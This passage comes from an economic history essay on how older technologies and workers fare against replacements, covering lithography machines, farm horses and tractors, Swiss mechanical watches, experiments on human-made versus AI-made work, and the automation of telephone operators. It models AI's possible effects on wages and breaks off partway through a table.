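Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, offer stronger evidence of a response to rivals. They examined ten new generations of lithography machine that manufacturers launched between 1972 and 2009. Each printed finer features at launch than the market-leading generation, yet some became dominant within a year, others took about a decade, and some never became dominant. Adner and Kapoor attribute these differences to two factors, whether the new machine needed masks and resists that nobody could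 yet supply and how much makers could still improve the old machine.

The contest between two generations of lithography machines, G-line and I-line, named after the wavelengths of light they used, comes closest to a sailing-ship effect. I-line machines could use existing masks and resists, so they faced few obstacles, but they took seven years to become dominant. For six years after they went on sale, the performance of G-line machines rose sharply as makers fitted larger lenses. Sorting cannot explain this improvement, because it appeared in individual machines. However, the timing alone doesn't prove that the threat caused it.

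Sometimes the older technology survived because its rivals had problems, which Adner and Kapoor call a "resilience illusion". In the late 1970s, an optical generation of chipmaking machines called projection had little room left to improve. Electron-beam and X-ray machines still failed to displace it because they lacked suitable resists, and the X-ray machines also lacked suitable masks. Projection lost the market quickly when G-line machines arrived, since these worked with the masks and resists that chipmakers already had.

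Interviews with people in the industry add some evidence about motives. Adner and Kapoor report that some firms made a last effort to get more out of an old generation while others moved to the new one. In other cases, firms solved a problem in the new technology and used the solution to improve the old. Sometimes the whole industry worked together to extend the old technology because the new one was late. Firms then improved the old machines because they could not yet rely on the replacement, which is almost the opposite of responding to competition.

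One weakness of the study is that Adner and Kapoor measured an old generation's room for improvement by how much it later improved. If firms gave up early on a machine they could have improved, this measure would understate its potential. They recognise this, but their interviewees agreed on which generations had reached their technical limits.

### Patents on car engines

In the 1990s, battery-electric cars became a rival to cars with combustion engines. To see whether makers of combustion engines responded, Sick and colleagues studied 62,422 patent families from 1985 to 2012, each a group of patents covering a single invention. About half concerned combustion engines. The combustion-engine share of the yearly total fell from more than 90 per cent in 1985 to about 60 per cent in 1995, then stayed between 60 and 70 per cent until 2008. From 1995 to 2008, the battery-electric share fell from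 nearly 40 per cent to about 20 per cent. Battery-electric patents then rose sharply and overtook combustion-engine patents by 2010.

Sick and colleagues interpret the years from 1995 to 2008 as a temporary sailing-ship effect, but the timing is odd. Work on combustion engines intensified while interest in electric cars was fading and carmakers were withdrawing some electric models. It levelled off after 2008, just as electric cars were becoming a serious threat. Carmakers also had other reasons to improve their engines, including the emissions rules that followed California's zero-emission programme of 1990. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate a response to electric cars from the effects of regulation and fuel prices.

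They make a better case against Howells's claim that such a response would be irrational. A carmaker in 1995 already had engine factories, experienced engineers and suppliers, and its customers had filling stations and were used to petrol cars. Electric cars had few of these advantages. Improving the engine could therefore be more profitable for an individual firm, even if electric cars were likely to replace petrol cars eventually.

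### How much time improvement buys

Lithography allows a rough estimate of the delay. When a new generation had the masks and resists it needed and the old one had little room to improve, the new one became dominant in three years on average. I-line also had the masks and resists it needed, but it took seven years to replace G-line, which was improving rapidly. The comparison suggests that improvement delayed G-line's replacement by about four years, though this is only one case and other differences between the machines may have contributed.

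Longer delays are harder to interpret. The generation after I-line took about a decade to become dominant. During that time, a new kind of mask reduced the smallest feature that I-line machines could print from 500 nanometres to 350. But the newer machines also lacked a suitable resist for years, so the improvement to I-line accounts for only part of the delay.

In most of the other cases, the old technology improved but was still replaced. Furr and Snow found that the efforts of carburettor makers only delayed the change to fuel injection. According to Jalopnik's *This Was The Last Carbureted Engine Sold New In America*, California was demanding stricter emissions equipment by the late 1980s, and the carburettor eventually disappeared from new American cars. Henderson cites earlier research on household iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting, all of which improved markedly when electric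 refrigerators, diesel locomotives and electric light appeared. Better gas lighting nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company, but electric light still replaced gas.

Optical lithography's success against X-ray lithography is the clearest case in which improvement changed the outcome, but even here, whether the incumbent survived depends on how it is defined. Eight of the ten generations that Adner and Kapoor studied were optical, so optical lithography as a whole survived while successive kinds of optical machine were replaced. An occupation can similarly keep its name while the work changes so much that people trained in the old version can no longer do it.

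Late improvement is therefore poor evidence that an incumbent will last, and it can mislead the people who depend on the incumbent. In McGrath's example, large integrated steel mills lost the cheap end of the market to smaller mills. The large mills' results improved for a while because the steel they still sold had higher profit margins, but the whole industry later went through a massive restructuring.

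The delay can still help those who use it to prepare. Many carburettor makers survived the change to fuel injection. Those that had built hybrids also made better fuel injection products, because they had begun to learn the new technology while still selling the old one.

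## Farm horses and the tractor

Competing technologies can also keep an old one in use longer by creating new work for it, as canals and railways did for horses between about 1750 and 1900. Tractors, lorries and cars then took over so much of the work that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to under 3 million in 1960. Economists have argued for decades about whether machines could displace human workers in the same way.

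### How canals and railways created work for horses

A horse can pull about fifty times as much cargo along a canal as it can in a cart on a road. When canal building took off in England around 1750, total demand for horses held steady or rose, although some observers had expected the country to need far fewer for transport. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that canals made transport so cheap that the amount of cargo grew enormously. It is hard to say whether the canal routes themselves employed more horses.

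Railways competed with horses more directly. Twenty-nine coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and three years later only one was left. The coaching town of Doncaster had 258 horses in 1839 but 60 in 1845, five years after the railway arrived. But trains could not carry people and goods door to door, so every station needed horses. According to *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), which draws on the historian F. M. L. Thompson, the number of horses pulling freight on British roads rose from 161,000 in 1851 to 832,000 in 1911. In the United States, the total number of horses and mules rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.5 million in 1910, according to Victorian Web.

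The railway therefore replaced coach horses, but it complemented cart horses only because trains had to stay on rails. Motor vehicles could go almost anywhere a horse could, and they quickly replaced town horses. The number of non-farm horses in the United States fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

### Why farms kept horses for so long

Farm horses lasted longer. Petrol tractors went on sale in 1902, but in 1940 more than half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than one in twenty had a tractor and neither horses nor mules. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, traced the change through farm censuses and government studies.

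| Year | Farms with horses or mules | Farms with tractors | Animals' share of pulling power on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 80 per cent | 14 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 1940 | 72 per cent | 23 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 1950 | 54 per cent | 47 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 1959–60 | 31 per cent | 72 per cent | 3 per cent |

In 1950 more than half of farms still kept draft animals, whether or not they still used them, but the animals supplied only about an eighth of the available pulling power.

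Farms used horses and tractors side by side for so long partly because early tractors could do only some of a horse's jobs. The first models weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. They were good at ploughing, but their weight, steel wheels and low clearance made them useless for weeding between rows of growing maize or cotton. Ploughing needed more power than any other job, and White, in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, notes that it often forced farmers to keep one or two more horses than they needed for the rest of the year. An early tractor could replace only those extra horses.

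Manufacturers then removed these limits one at a time. The Farmall of 1924 stood high enough to work between rows of growing crops, and had a rotating shaft that could drive towed machinery. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors better at hauling loads and let farmers use them on widely separated fields. Within six years, 95 per cent of new American tractors had rubber tyres. In 1934 International Harvester, the maker of the Farmall, began selling a smaller model for farms with a single horse or mule. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed any horses.

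A farmer had to feed his horses whether or not they worked, so as long as he needed them for weeding, he could also use them for hauling at little extra cost. Once a tractor could do the weeding, a horse was worth keeping only if hauling alone justified its full cost. A task that machines cannot do may therefore protect several tasks that machines can do, but only until someone automates the first task too.

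Falling prices also kept horses in use. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 cost less than half as much as in 1915. Tractors reduced the demand for horses, and they also made feed cheaper by freeing land and raising output. Because the market for horses was national, tractors on northern farms made horses cheaper in the South. In one group of southern states, only 1.3 per cent of farms had tractors in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920. Dealers in Caterpillar tractors in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South to reduce the supply in California.

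Horse prices had fallen far enough to keep existing animals competitive with tractors, but at those prices few breeders found it worthwhile to raise new ones. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the small difference in cost between horses and tractors was therefore temporary. The price changes misled many later historians, who compared the costs, found little difference and concluded that the two were evenly matched.

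To test this, they compared the price of a mature horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio similar to Tobin's q for company investment. A lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio reduced the number of foals, relative to all horses, by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. By 1931 the Department of Agriculture was warning that breeders produced only half the foals needed to maintain the population. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. In the mid-1920s animals still did most of the pulling on farms, but they made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new investment in farm power.

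The number of horses was therefore a late sign of their decline. An occupation can shrink in the same way if employers stop hiring beginners while experienced workers stay in their jobs.

Some farmers also kept animals they no longer needed out of attachment. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940 and federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 per cent of them. By 1956 the share was close to half. Olmstead and Rhode think farmers' reluctance to send animals to slaughter slowed the change, but they give more weight to the limits of early tractors.

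### Predictions that farms would always need horses

Even tractor sellers expected farmers to keep some horses. In 1915 an International Harvester sales booklet told farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs, according to Gas Engine Magazine's *Tractors Get the Nod Over Horses in 1915* (1980). Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South* reports that as tractors spread through the Midwest, the South's leading farm journal insisted that animals which had served people for thousands of years would not vanish because of an inventor. The review adds that others repeated the claim until the mules were almost gone.

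These forecasts were accurate for about 25 years. The booklet correctly described what the tractors of 1915 could not do, and light jobs were among the last that horses kept. But it was wrong to say "always", because engineers later built tractors that could do those jobs.

### Leontief's comparison and the reply from comparative advantage

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, compared workers to farm horses, a comparison Brynjolfsson and McAfee later answered. He expected human labour to lose its importance because earlier machines had replaced muscle, while computers were beginning to replace the work of the nervous system. In a passage reprinted by Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions.

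Leontief had also used horses to show why productivity figures can mislead. If tractors replace eight of a farm's ten horses and the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse rises fivefold, even though the remaining horses work no better than before and the farmer needs them less. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) warned that output per worker can rise for the same reason. But he thought people need not accept the horses' fate, because they can reason and vote, and he proposed shorter working hours and public support for incomes.

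His fears about employment have not come true so far. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that American unemployment has generally stayed well below its 1982 peak. But this record is weak evidence about the future, because in 1900, after 150 years of new machines, horses still had at least as much work as before.

Many economists reply to Leontief with the principle of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than a rival would. Even if machines are better at everything, they cannot have a comparative advantage in everything. In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors used this principle to argue that most workers would still have useful tasks in a much more automated economy.

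*Learning (more) from horse employment history* tests the argument on a small farm with one horse, one tractor and three acres to plough each day. The farmer can sell any spare capacity as haulage. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles of haulage (a ton-mile is a ton of goods moved one mile), and the tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because each acre it ploughs means 5 ton-miles of lost haulage, compared with 10 for the tractor.

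| What the horse does | What the tractor does | Haulage left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ploughs 3 acres, then hauls | 20 ton-miles |
| Hauls all day | Ploughs 3 acres, then hauls | 25 ton-miles |
| Ploughs 1 acre | Ploughs 2 acres, then hauls | 30 ton-miles |

The horse is best used for ploughing, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles a day. It is worth keeping only if the extra haulage earns more than its upkeep. If upkeep is 80 cents a day and haulage earns 10 cents a ton-mile after other costs, the horse is worth a dollar a day and the farmer should keep it. If competition from other tractors cuts the return to 6 cents, the horse is worth 60 cents a day and the farmer should sell it, even though its comparative advantage has not changed.

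The economic historian Gregory Clark made the same point about England's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901. Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes him as writing that all of them could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed. A worker can have a comparative advantage in a task and still not earn enough from it to live on.

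Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026), a recent defence of the principle, argues that AI has to specialise and leave other work to people because computing power is scarce. Scarcity does matter in the example, where the horse earns something only because the tractor's hours are limited. But manufacturers can build more tractors, and the number on American farms grew from about one million in 1929 to more than 4.5 million in 1960.

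Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to a future in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He finds that wages would approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, just as a horse is worth the tractor time it frees. Labour's share of income would shrink towards zero as computing power grew, though wages themselves need not fall.

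*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions. Moving around and handling objects come easily to people but can take a machine far more computation than mathematics does. If automating physical work takes enough computation, people could keep doing it for a long time and continue to receive a substantial share of income. They would keep that share indefinitely only if computing power stopped growing or some physical work were impossible to automate. For a similar reason, farmers with early tractors still used horses for weeding until the Farmall arrived.

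### When cheaper goods are not enough

Horses fell below the upkeep threshold even though tractors made feed cheaper. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests, in a comment by its author, that the other costs of keeping a horse did not fall in the same way. A horse also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode report that American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944. Farms had about 12.6 million of these animals that year, so each took about 63 hours of care, far more than an idle tractor needs.

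The same point gives people some protection that horses lacked. AI could reduce the cost of almost everything people buy, whereas tractors mainly reduced the cost of feed. The essay's author accepts that this weakens the comparison, and he offers a simple model of what would happen to wages. Total output in the model is

H × L^a × K^(1 − a) + R × M.

The first part is what people produce with their tools, where L is the number of workers, K is the value of their tools and equipment, and H measures how productive people and tools are together. The second part is what fully automated machines produce, where M is the value of those machines and R is their productivity. The exponent a is labour's share of the income from human production, traditionally about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for capital.

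Investors can put their money into tools for people or into automated machines, and they move it until both earn the same return. If automated machines improve faster, investors provide fewer tools per worker, and each worker produces less. Working this through, the wage is proportional to

H × (H / R)^((1 − a) / a).

If a is two-thirds, the second exponent is one-half, and the wage grows at about 1.5 times the growth rate of H minus half the growth rate of R. To keep wages from falling, technology that helps people work (H) must improve at least a third as fast as technology that works without them (R).

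If H grows by 2 per cent a year and R by 6 per cent, wages stay the same. If R grows by 10 per cent instead, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in about 35 years. They would eventually drop below the cost of living, even though people's tools improved every year. The model measures wages in goods, so the calculation already allows for goods becoming cheaper.

The model treats the output of people and machines as the same product, so nobody in it pays extra for human work. It also assumes that investors can always build more automated machines at the same rate of return, without running short of land, energy or materials. Despite these simplifications, it shows that wages depend on how fast automated machines improve, as well as on how good people's tools are.

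### Are people different because they can use new tools?

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people are unlikely to share the horses' fate. He was replying to critics including Barnett (2025), whose model in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. In that model, a huge increase in AI workers lowers wages just as a huge increase in human workers would, unless investment or technology catches up.

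Tabarrok answers that AI and people are not perfect substitutes. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes only if one replaces the other at the same rate in every task. An AI system that does the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. He thinks engines were roughly perfect substitutes for horses, because engines were about 100 times better at everything.

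The farm evidence contradicts him on horses. Early tractors were excellent at ploughing but useless for weeding, and Olmstead and Rhode describe the two sources of power as imperfect substitutes in the first decades. Csorba reports that as late as 1956 horses still pulled the machinery for about 12 per cent of the land sown with maize and cotton planters, but only about 2 per cent of the land sown with grain drills. The tractor in the three-acre example is also an imperfect substitute, since it is five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling, yet the horse's work can still be worth less than its upkeep.

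How close the substitutes are matters more than whether they are perfect. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly employers switch from one input to another when their relative price changes. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), with other capital held constant, an increase in AI raises wages if the elasticity between AI and labour is below about 3 and lowers them if it is higher. Tabarrok notes that the elasticity between high-skilled and less-skilled workers is just under 2. If AI and people were no closer substitutes than that, his optimism would be justified in this model, but AI could become a closer substitute for people as it improves, as tractors did for horses with each new design.

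A person's strengths may also count for less when a task is part of a longer process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that giving a step to AI can be cheapest for a firm even when a person has the comparative advantage in it, because the cost also depends on how the firm does the steps before and after. Something similar happened to horses as manufacturers redesigned farm implements for tractors.

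Tabarrok's better argument is that people can use new technology, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. Horses did benefit from technology that people arranged for them, such as canals and mowing machines, and breeders made them stronger. But when a new machine replaced horses, they could not switch to operating it, as their drivers could. In early twentieth-century Britain, road transport workers were still the largest group of transport workers, and some had begun to drive electric trams. Farmers who bought tractors could work more land.

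Not everyone on the farm gained in this way. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had reduced the need for labour by the equivalent of 1.7 million workers, about a quarter of the number then employed on American farms. Many people left for factories and offices, where machines still needed operators or could not do the work. The tractor made the farmer more productive because somebody had to drive it. If an AI system can also do the driving, nobody is needed for that job, so Tabarrok's argument depends on people continuing to find work that adds to what the machines can do alone.

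He also expects investment to raise wages, because both people and AI need capital. In the toy model it does not, because the value of tools per worker depends only on how productive people are compared with automated machines. Once investors have provided that amount, all further investment goes into automation. Wages rise only if H improves fast enough. Investment would raise wages more if automated machines were less direct substitutes for people.

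Tabarrok accepts that his case is not a proof. He would worry if robots became as capable as people but stayed fairly expensive, since they could take many jobs without making society much richer. He would also worry if AI produced a new good that human workers could not make and that people spent most of their money on. His remaining argument, that people will own the AI systems and spend the proceeds on human services, depends on who those owners are and what they want to buy.

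### The work horses still do

In the 1950s horses still had a niche on small farms in the American South. Labour there was relatively cheap, and government limits on planting left many farmers with only a few acres of cotton or tobacco, too few to pay for a tractor and its equipment. Csorba found that about a third of American farms used horses or mules for at least one day of farm work in 1956. But two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days that year, mostly with light implements such as planters. He expected the niche to shrink as small farms merged, since larger farms could make better use of a tractor.

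Horses later recovered in a different role. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States in January 1999. About 3.2 million of them were on farms, more than in 1960, and owners kept almost all of them for recreation. Even better engines can't replace horses in racing and pony rides, because the customer is paying for a horse.

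## Mechanical watches and the demand for human-made work

Buyers of mechanical watches, like owners of riding horses, pay for something other than performance. Quartz watches, which use a battery and a vibrating crystal, are cheaper and more accurate than mechanical watches, which run on a spring. Yet mechanical watches made up about 86 per cent of the value of Switzerland's wristwatch exports in 2024, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports* (2025). Some people expect human work to survive alongside AI in a similar way, because customers will pay extra for things a person made.

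### The collapse and return of Swiss watchmaking

Works in Progress' *Watch men* reports that the Swiss held more than 80 per cent of the world watch market in 1945. Their industry still employed around 90,000 people in 1970, a year after the first quartz watch went on sale. The Swiss had built a quartz prototype in 1962 but had little interest in retooling their factories to mass-produce it. Japanese firms mass-produced quartz watches instead, and prices fell by a factor of 100 during the 1970s.

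Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, reports that Switzerland's share of world watch exports by value fell from 55 per cent to about 30 per cent within a decade. Its share by number of watches fell from 45 per cent to 10 per cent. By 1984 the industry employed just over 30,000 people, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry.

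Quartz was probably not the only cause of the decline. Swiss exports of watches and movements (the mechanisms inside watches) kept growing until 1974, when they reached 84.4 million. Europa Star's *Debunking the quartz crisis* attributes the decline to a rapid rise in the Swiss franc and an industry split among too many firms. This is compatible with quartz also being a cause, since a strong franc does more damage when foreign customers have a cheap alternative.

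By 2008 Switzerland again had about 55 per cent of world watch exports by value, although it made only about 2 per cent of the 1.2 billion watches produced that year. The export share is an estimate, because complete world figures do not exist after 1995.

| Producer, 2008 | Watches | Average export price |
|---|---|---|
| China | 550.3 million | $2 |
| Hong Kong | 425.8 million | $11 |
| Switzerland, quartz | about 21.8 million | $211 |
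| Switzerland, mechanical | about 4.3 million | $2,612 |

About one in every 280 new watches worldwide was Swiss and mechanical, but these watches made up more than 70 per cent of the value of Swiss watch exports.

### How an obsolete watch became a luxury

Once a two-dollar watch could keep good time, few people had reason to pay much for accuracy. Makers of mechanical watches stopped competing on it and sold craft, rarity and status instead. Raffaelli traced the change through 700 advertisements that Swiss watch companies placed in three trade journals between 1970 and 2008. He also interviewed 115 people, including executives, retailers and collectors.

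Before 1983, 44 per cent of the advertisements mentioned mechanical technology and 43 per cent mentioned quartz. The Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch sold as a fashion accessory, was launched in 1983. In 1984, 8 per cent of the advertisements mentioned mechanical technology and 75 per cent mentioned quartz. By 2006, 78 per cent mentioned mechanical technology and none mentioned quartz.

The companies also changed how they advertised. Only 5 per cent of advertisements before 1983 mentioned when the company was founded, compared with 28 per cent from 1990 onwards. References to Switzerland rose from 18 per cent in 1974 to an average of 48 per cent after 1990. In the early years 71 per cent of advertisements made claims about usefulness, while claims about status became much more common later. Patek Philippe told customers that they never really own its watches but look after them for the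 next generation.

Raffaelli concludes that watchmakers revived demand by giving the old technology a new meaning. His doctoral thesis, *Identity and Institutional Change in a Mature Field*, also credits "institutional leaders and guardians", who preserved the craft while changing how people thought of it. Public bodies supported them, including Switzerland's federal patent and trademark office, which ran a "Swissness" project to protect the national identity of Swiss products, especially watches.

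Advertisements are better evidence of what companies claimed than of why customers bought watches, and companies may have been responding to existing demand. Raffaelli also dated his periods partly by the industry's sales figures and main events, so we would expect the advertisements to differ somewhat between periods.

Donzé (2011), in *The Comeback of the Swiss Watch Industry on the World Market*, agrees that marketing mattered but gives equal weight to cheaper production. He studied the Swatch Group, which employed more than a quarter of the industry's Swiss workers in 1990. The group concentrated movement production in one company, automated more of the work and opened plants in Asia. Omega, Longines and Rado, three of its most prestigious brands, stopped making their own movements between 1984 and 1987. Some customers who paid for craftsmanship were therefore buying movements from a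 centralised and increasingly automated supplier, so a preference for an old technology does not always protect the people who used to make it by hand.

### What the niche needs and how many people it employs

Sales, output and employment have diverged since the recovery. The table combines figures from *Swiss Watch Industry 2026* (Faurote, 2026), the industry federation, and Swissinfo's *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid*.

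| Measure | Earlier figure | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristwatches exported | 28.1 million (2015) | 14.6 million | −48 per cent |
| Value of those watches | CHF 20.2 billion (2015) | CHF 24.4 billion | +21 per cent |
| People employed | 57,300 (2013) | 64,807 | +13 per cent |

These figures include quartz watches, but the pattern is the same for mechanical watches alone. Between 2018 and 2024, the number exported fell by 29 per cent to 5.4 million, while their total value rose by 30 per cent to CHF 21.2 billion.

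Over the decade, jobs followed the value of exports more closely than the number of watches. That link has recently weakened. Exports in the first ten months of 2026 were worth CHF 22 billion, 3.4 per cent more than a year earlier, according to La Télé's *Les exportations horlogères suisses progressent de 9,1 % en octobre* (2026). Yet WorldTempus' *Letter from the Editor* described layoffs as "rife" that October. Companies that make parts are particularly vulnerable to falling output. Faurote reports that 43 per cent of suppliers in a Deloitte survey called the long-term fall in volumes a major structural risk.

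The niche depends heavily on rich buyers. Watches with an export price above CHF 3,000 made up about 13 per cent of watches exported in 2025 but 80 per cent of their value. Demand from such buyers can fall quickly. The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* records that exports to China dropped by more than a third in two years.

Buyers also need proof that a watch is genuine. In 2025 the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry dealt with seizures of 221,961 counterfeit pieces and got online platforms to remove more than 1.3 million listings. Supply must also stay limited, because a watch that everyone owns is a poor sign of status. This directly restricts employment, since makers cannot hire many more people to produce many more watches without reducing the status each watch confers.

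In 2025 the Swiss watch industry exported CHF 25.6 billion of goods and employed about 65,000 people, or roughly CHF 395,000 of exports per worker. At that ratio, a million more jobs would require nearly CHF 400 billion of extra exports a year, more than fifteen times the present total, and the industry already sells to rich buyers all over the world.

The recovery also came too late for many people who had lost their jobs. A watchmaker dismissed at 45 in 1980 would have been 73 in 2008.

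### Experiments on human-made and AI-made work

A buyer can tell from a watch's mechanism whether it is mechanical or quartz. With pictures, poems and software, buyers often can't tell whether a person or an AI made the work, so any extra value they place on human work may depend on what they are told or guess.

When researchers ask directly, most people say they prefer human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, though they did not have to pay anything.

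Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested the preference with real money. They recruited 1,025 Americans for three studies of simple computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals each improved a basic game by instructing an AI coding agent. For comparison, an AI model wrote its own instructions for the same kind of agent, but it had only one attempt per game and could not test the result. The amateurs and other participants then stated how much they would pay to play an improved game for at least a minute instead of the basic one, under a payment rule that gave them a reason to answer honestly.

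In the first study, players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs' games, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. They valued the professionals' games more than the amateurs', but still 0.16 standard deviations less than the AI's. Before seeing the AI's idea, the professionals had expected players to offer 17 cents more for their games than for the AI's.

To find out whether players cared who had designed a game, the researchers told only some of them. The AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents when players did not know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. The difference of 0.8 cents was far from statistically significant (p = 0.79). Players who were told remembered the designer correctly for 93 per cent of games, so they had not overlooked the information. It also made no difference whether players knew that their money would go to the human designer.

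This is good evidence against a large premium for human-designed games, but it doesn't rule out a small one. A rough calculation from the reported p-value suggests that the experiment could have missed a premium of about 6 cents, a sixth of what players paid for an amateur's game. The "human" games also contained AI-written code, so the experiment compared human direction with AI direction. Customers may care more about a work that a person made without AI help.

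Studies that tell people who made an artwork have often found a premium for human-made work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same painting less, and thought it less beautiful and valuable, after being told that AI had made it. Most of these experiments measured ratings rather than payments, which may explain part of the difference from the games study. People may also care more about who made a painting than about who designed a one-minute game.

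Chen and her co-authors then analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was made by a person or AI, and then named a favourite. The median participant was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for differences between people and pictures, and it was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

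Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, and many of them believed that a person had made it. The data cannot show whether people liked a picture because they thought it was human-made, or thought it was human-made because they liked it. People chose their favourite at the end of this test, but a similar pattern appeared in an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale was associated with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of judging a poem human-written, although the AI's poems received higher ratings overall.

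So buyers can still pay a premium for human work when they cannot tell it from AI work, but the premium may not go to human makers. If a buyer pays more for an AI picture because he wrongly believes a person painted it, the extra money goes to the seller. Artists who want to earn the premium therefore need something like the watch industry's proof of origin, though the games study suggests that for some products even reliable proof may be worth very little.

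### Whether spending will shift towards human services

Tabarrok's case against the horse comparison relied partly on the idea that people would spend the proceeds of AI on human services. The argument is that as machines make most goods cheaper, people can buy all they want and still have money left. They may then spend more on things they value because a person provides them, such as coaching, live music or a chess match between two people.

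A standard model of demand shows when this would happen. The ratio of spending on human services to spending on machine-made goods is

b × (price of human services / price of machine-made goods)^(1 − σ),

where b measures how much customers like human services, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between human services and machine-made goods. Suppose that human services start with 10 per cent of spending, and machine-made goods then become 100 times cheaper relative to them. If σ is 0.5, the share spent on human services rises to about 53 per cent. If σ is 1.5, it falls to about 1 per cent. The prediction therefore depends on customers treating machines as a poor replacement for a person.

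Demand for human work is more likely to survive for a coach or a musician in the same room as the customer than for a computer game designer, because the customer can see who is providing the service and may value the relationship itself. Customers have less proof that a person is involved when a service comes by text or telephone.

A larger share of spending also doesn't necessarily create proportionally more jobs. A famous musician can charge more for a ticket without hiring anyone, and much of the extra money may go to the most expensive sellers. *High-end boom masks Swiss watch industry polarisation* (Swithinbank, 2026) reports that ultra-luxury watches account for three-quarters of the Swiss watch industry's growth.

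Tastes can change too. In the example with σ at 0.5, if customers came to value human services half as much, halving b, the share would reach only about 36 per cent instead of 53. People who grow up with AI tutors and companions may see less reason to pay for human ones, or they might prize human company more as it becomes rarer. Mechanical watches nearly disappeared from Swiss advertisements in 1984 but dominated them by 1996, which shows how far a market can move within a generation. Companies that sell AI services can also advertise, and they have an incentive to persuade customers that a human provider is not worth the extra cost.

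## Telephone operators and lift operators

Some telephone subscribers were upset at having to dial their own calls, and some lift passengers were afraid to ride without an attendant. These feelings did not save either job, but both lasted for decades after machines could first do part of the work. In 1940, half a century after the invention of automatic switching, American telephone companies still employed about 153,000 operators. New York still had tens of thousands of lift operators in 1950, although automatic lifts for private houses had been on sale since about 1900.

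### Why dial telephones took so long to spread

In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first mechanical system for connecting calls. Allegedly, the local operator was a competitor's wife and was redirecting calls meant for Strowger. In later versions, turning a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where switches moved until they joined the two lines. AT&T, which provided most of America's telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It converted its last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company records, newspapers and census data to find out why the change took so long.

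AT&T tested automatic switchboards in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor improved the service. By 1917 the machines could match operators for speed and accuracy, and the company's engineers recommended them for large cities with several exchanges. The engineers expected them to cut the number of operators there by 70 to 80 per cent.

Connecting calls was only part of an operator's work. In a large exchange, one operator took the caller's request and usually passed it to a second, who rang the other subscriber. The first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times. She also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know how to reach someone. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls or dealt with faults.

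AT&T had built the rest of its business around its operators, so replacing them meant changing much more than the switchboard. Subscribers needed new telephones, numbers and directories, and some exchanges needed new buildings. The company used newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach people to dial. It also needed regulators' approval to change its prices. Callers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, followed by a four-digit number, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers on the dial to let them dial the start of the exchange's name.

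Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can delay automation. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines its own task with switching, which all the activities share. Automating either task saves α/2. Using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, saves a further β because the two then fit together. The last column of the table illustrates this with α = 0.2 and β = 0.15.

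| Method | Running cost of an activity | Illustration |
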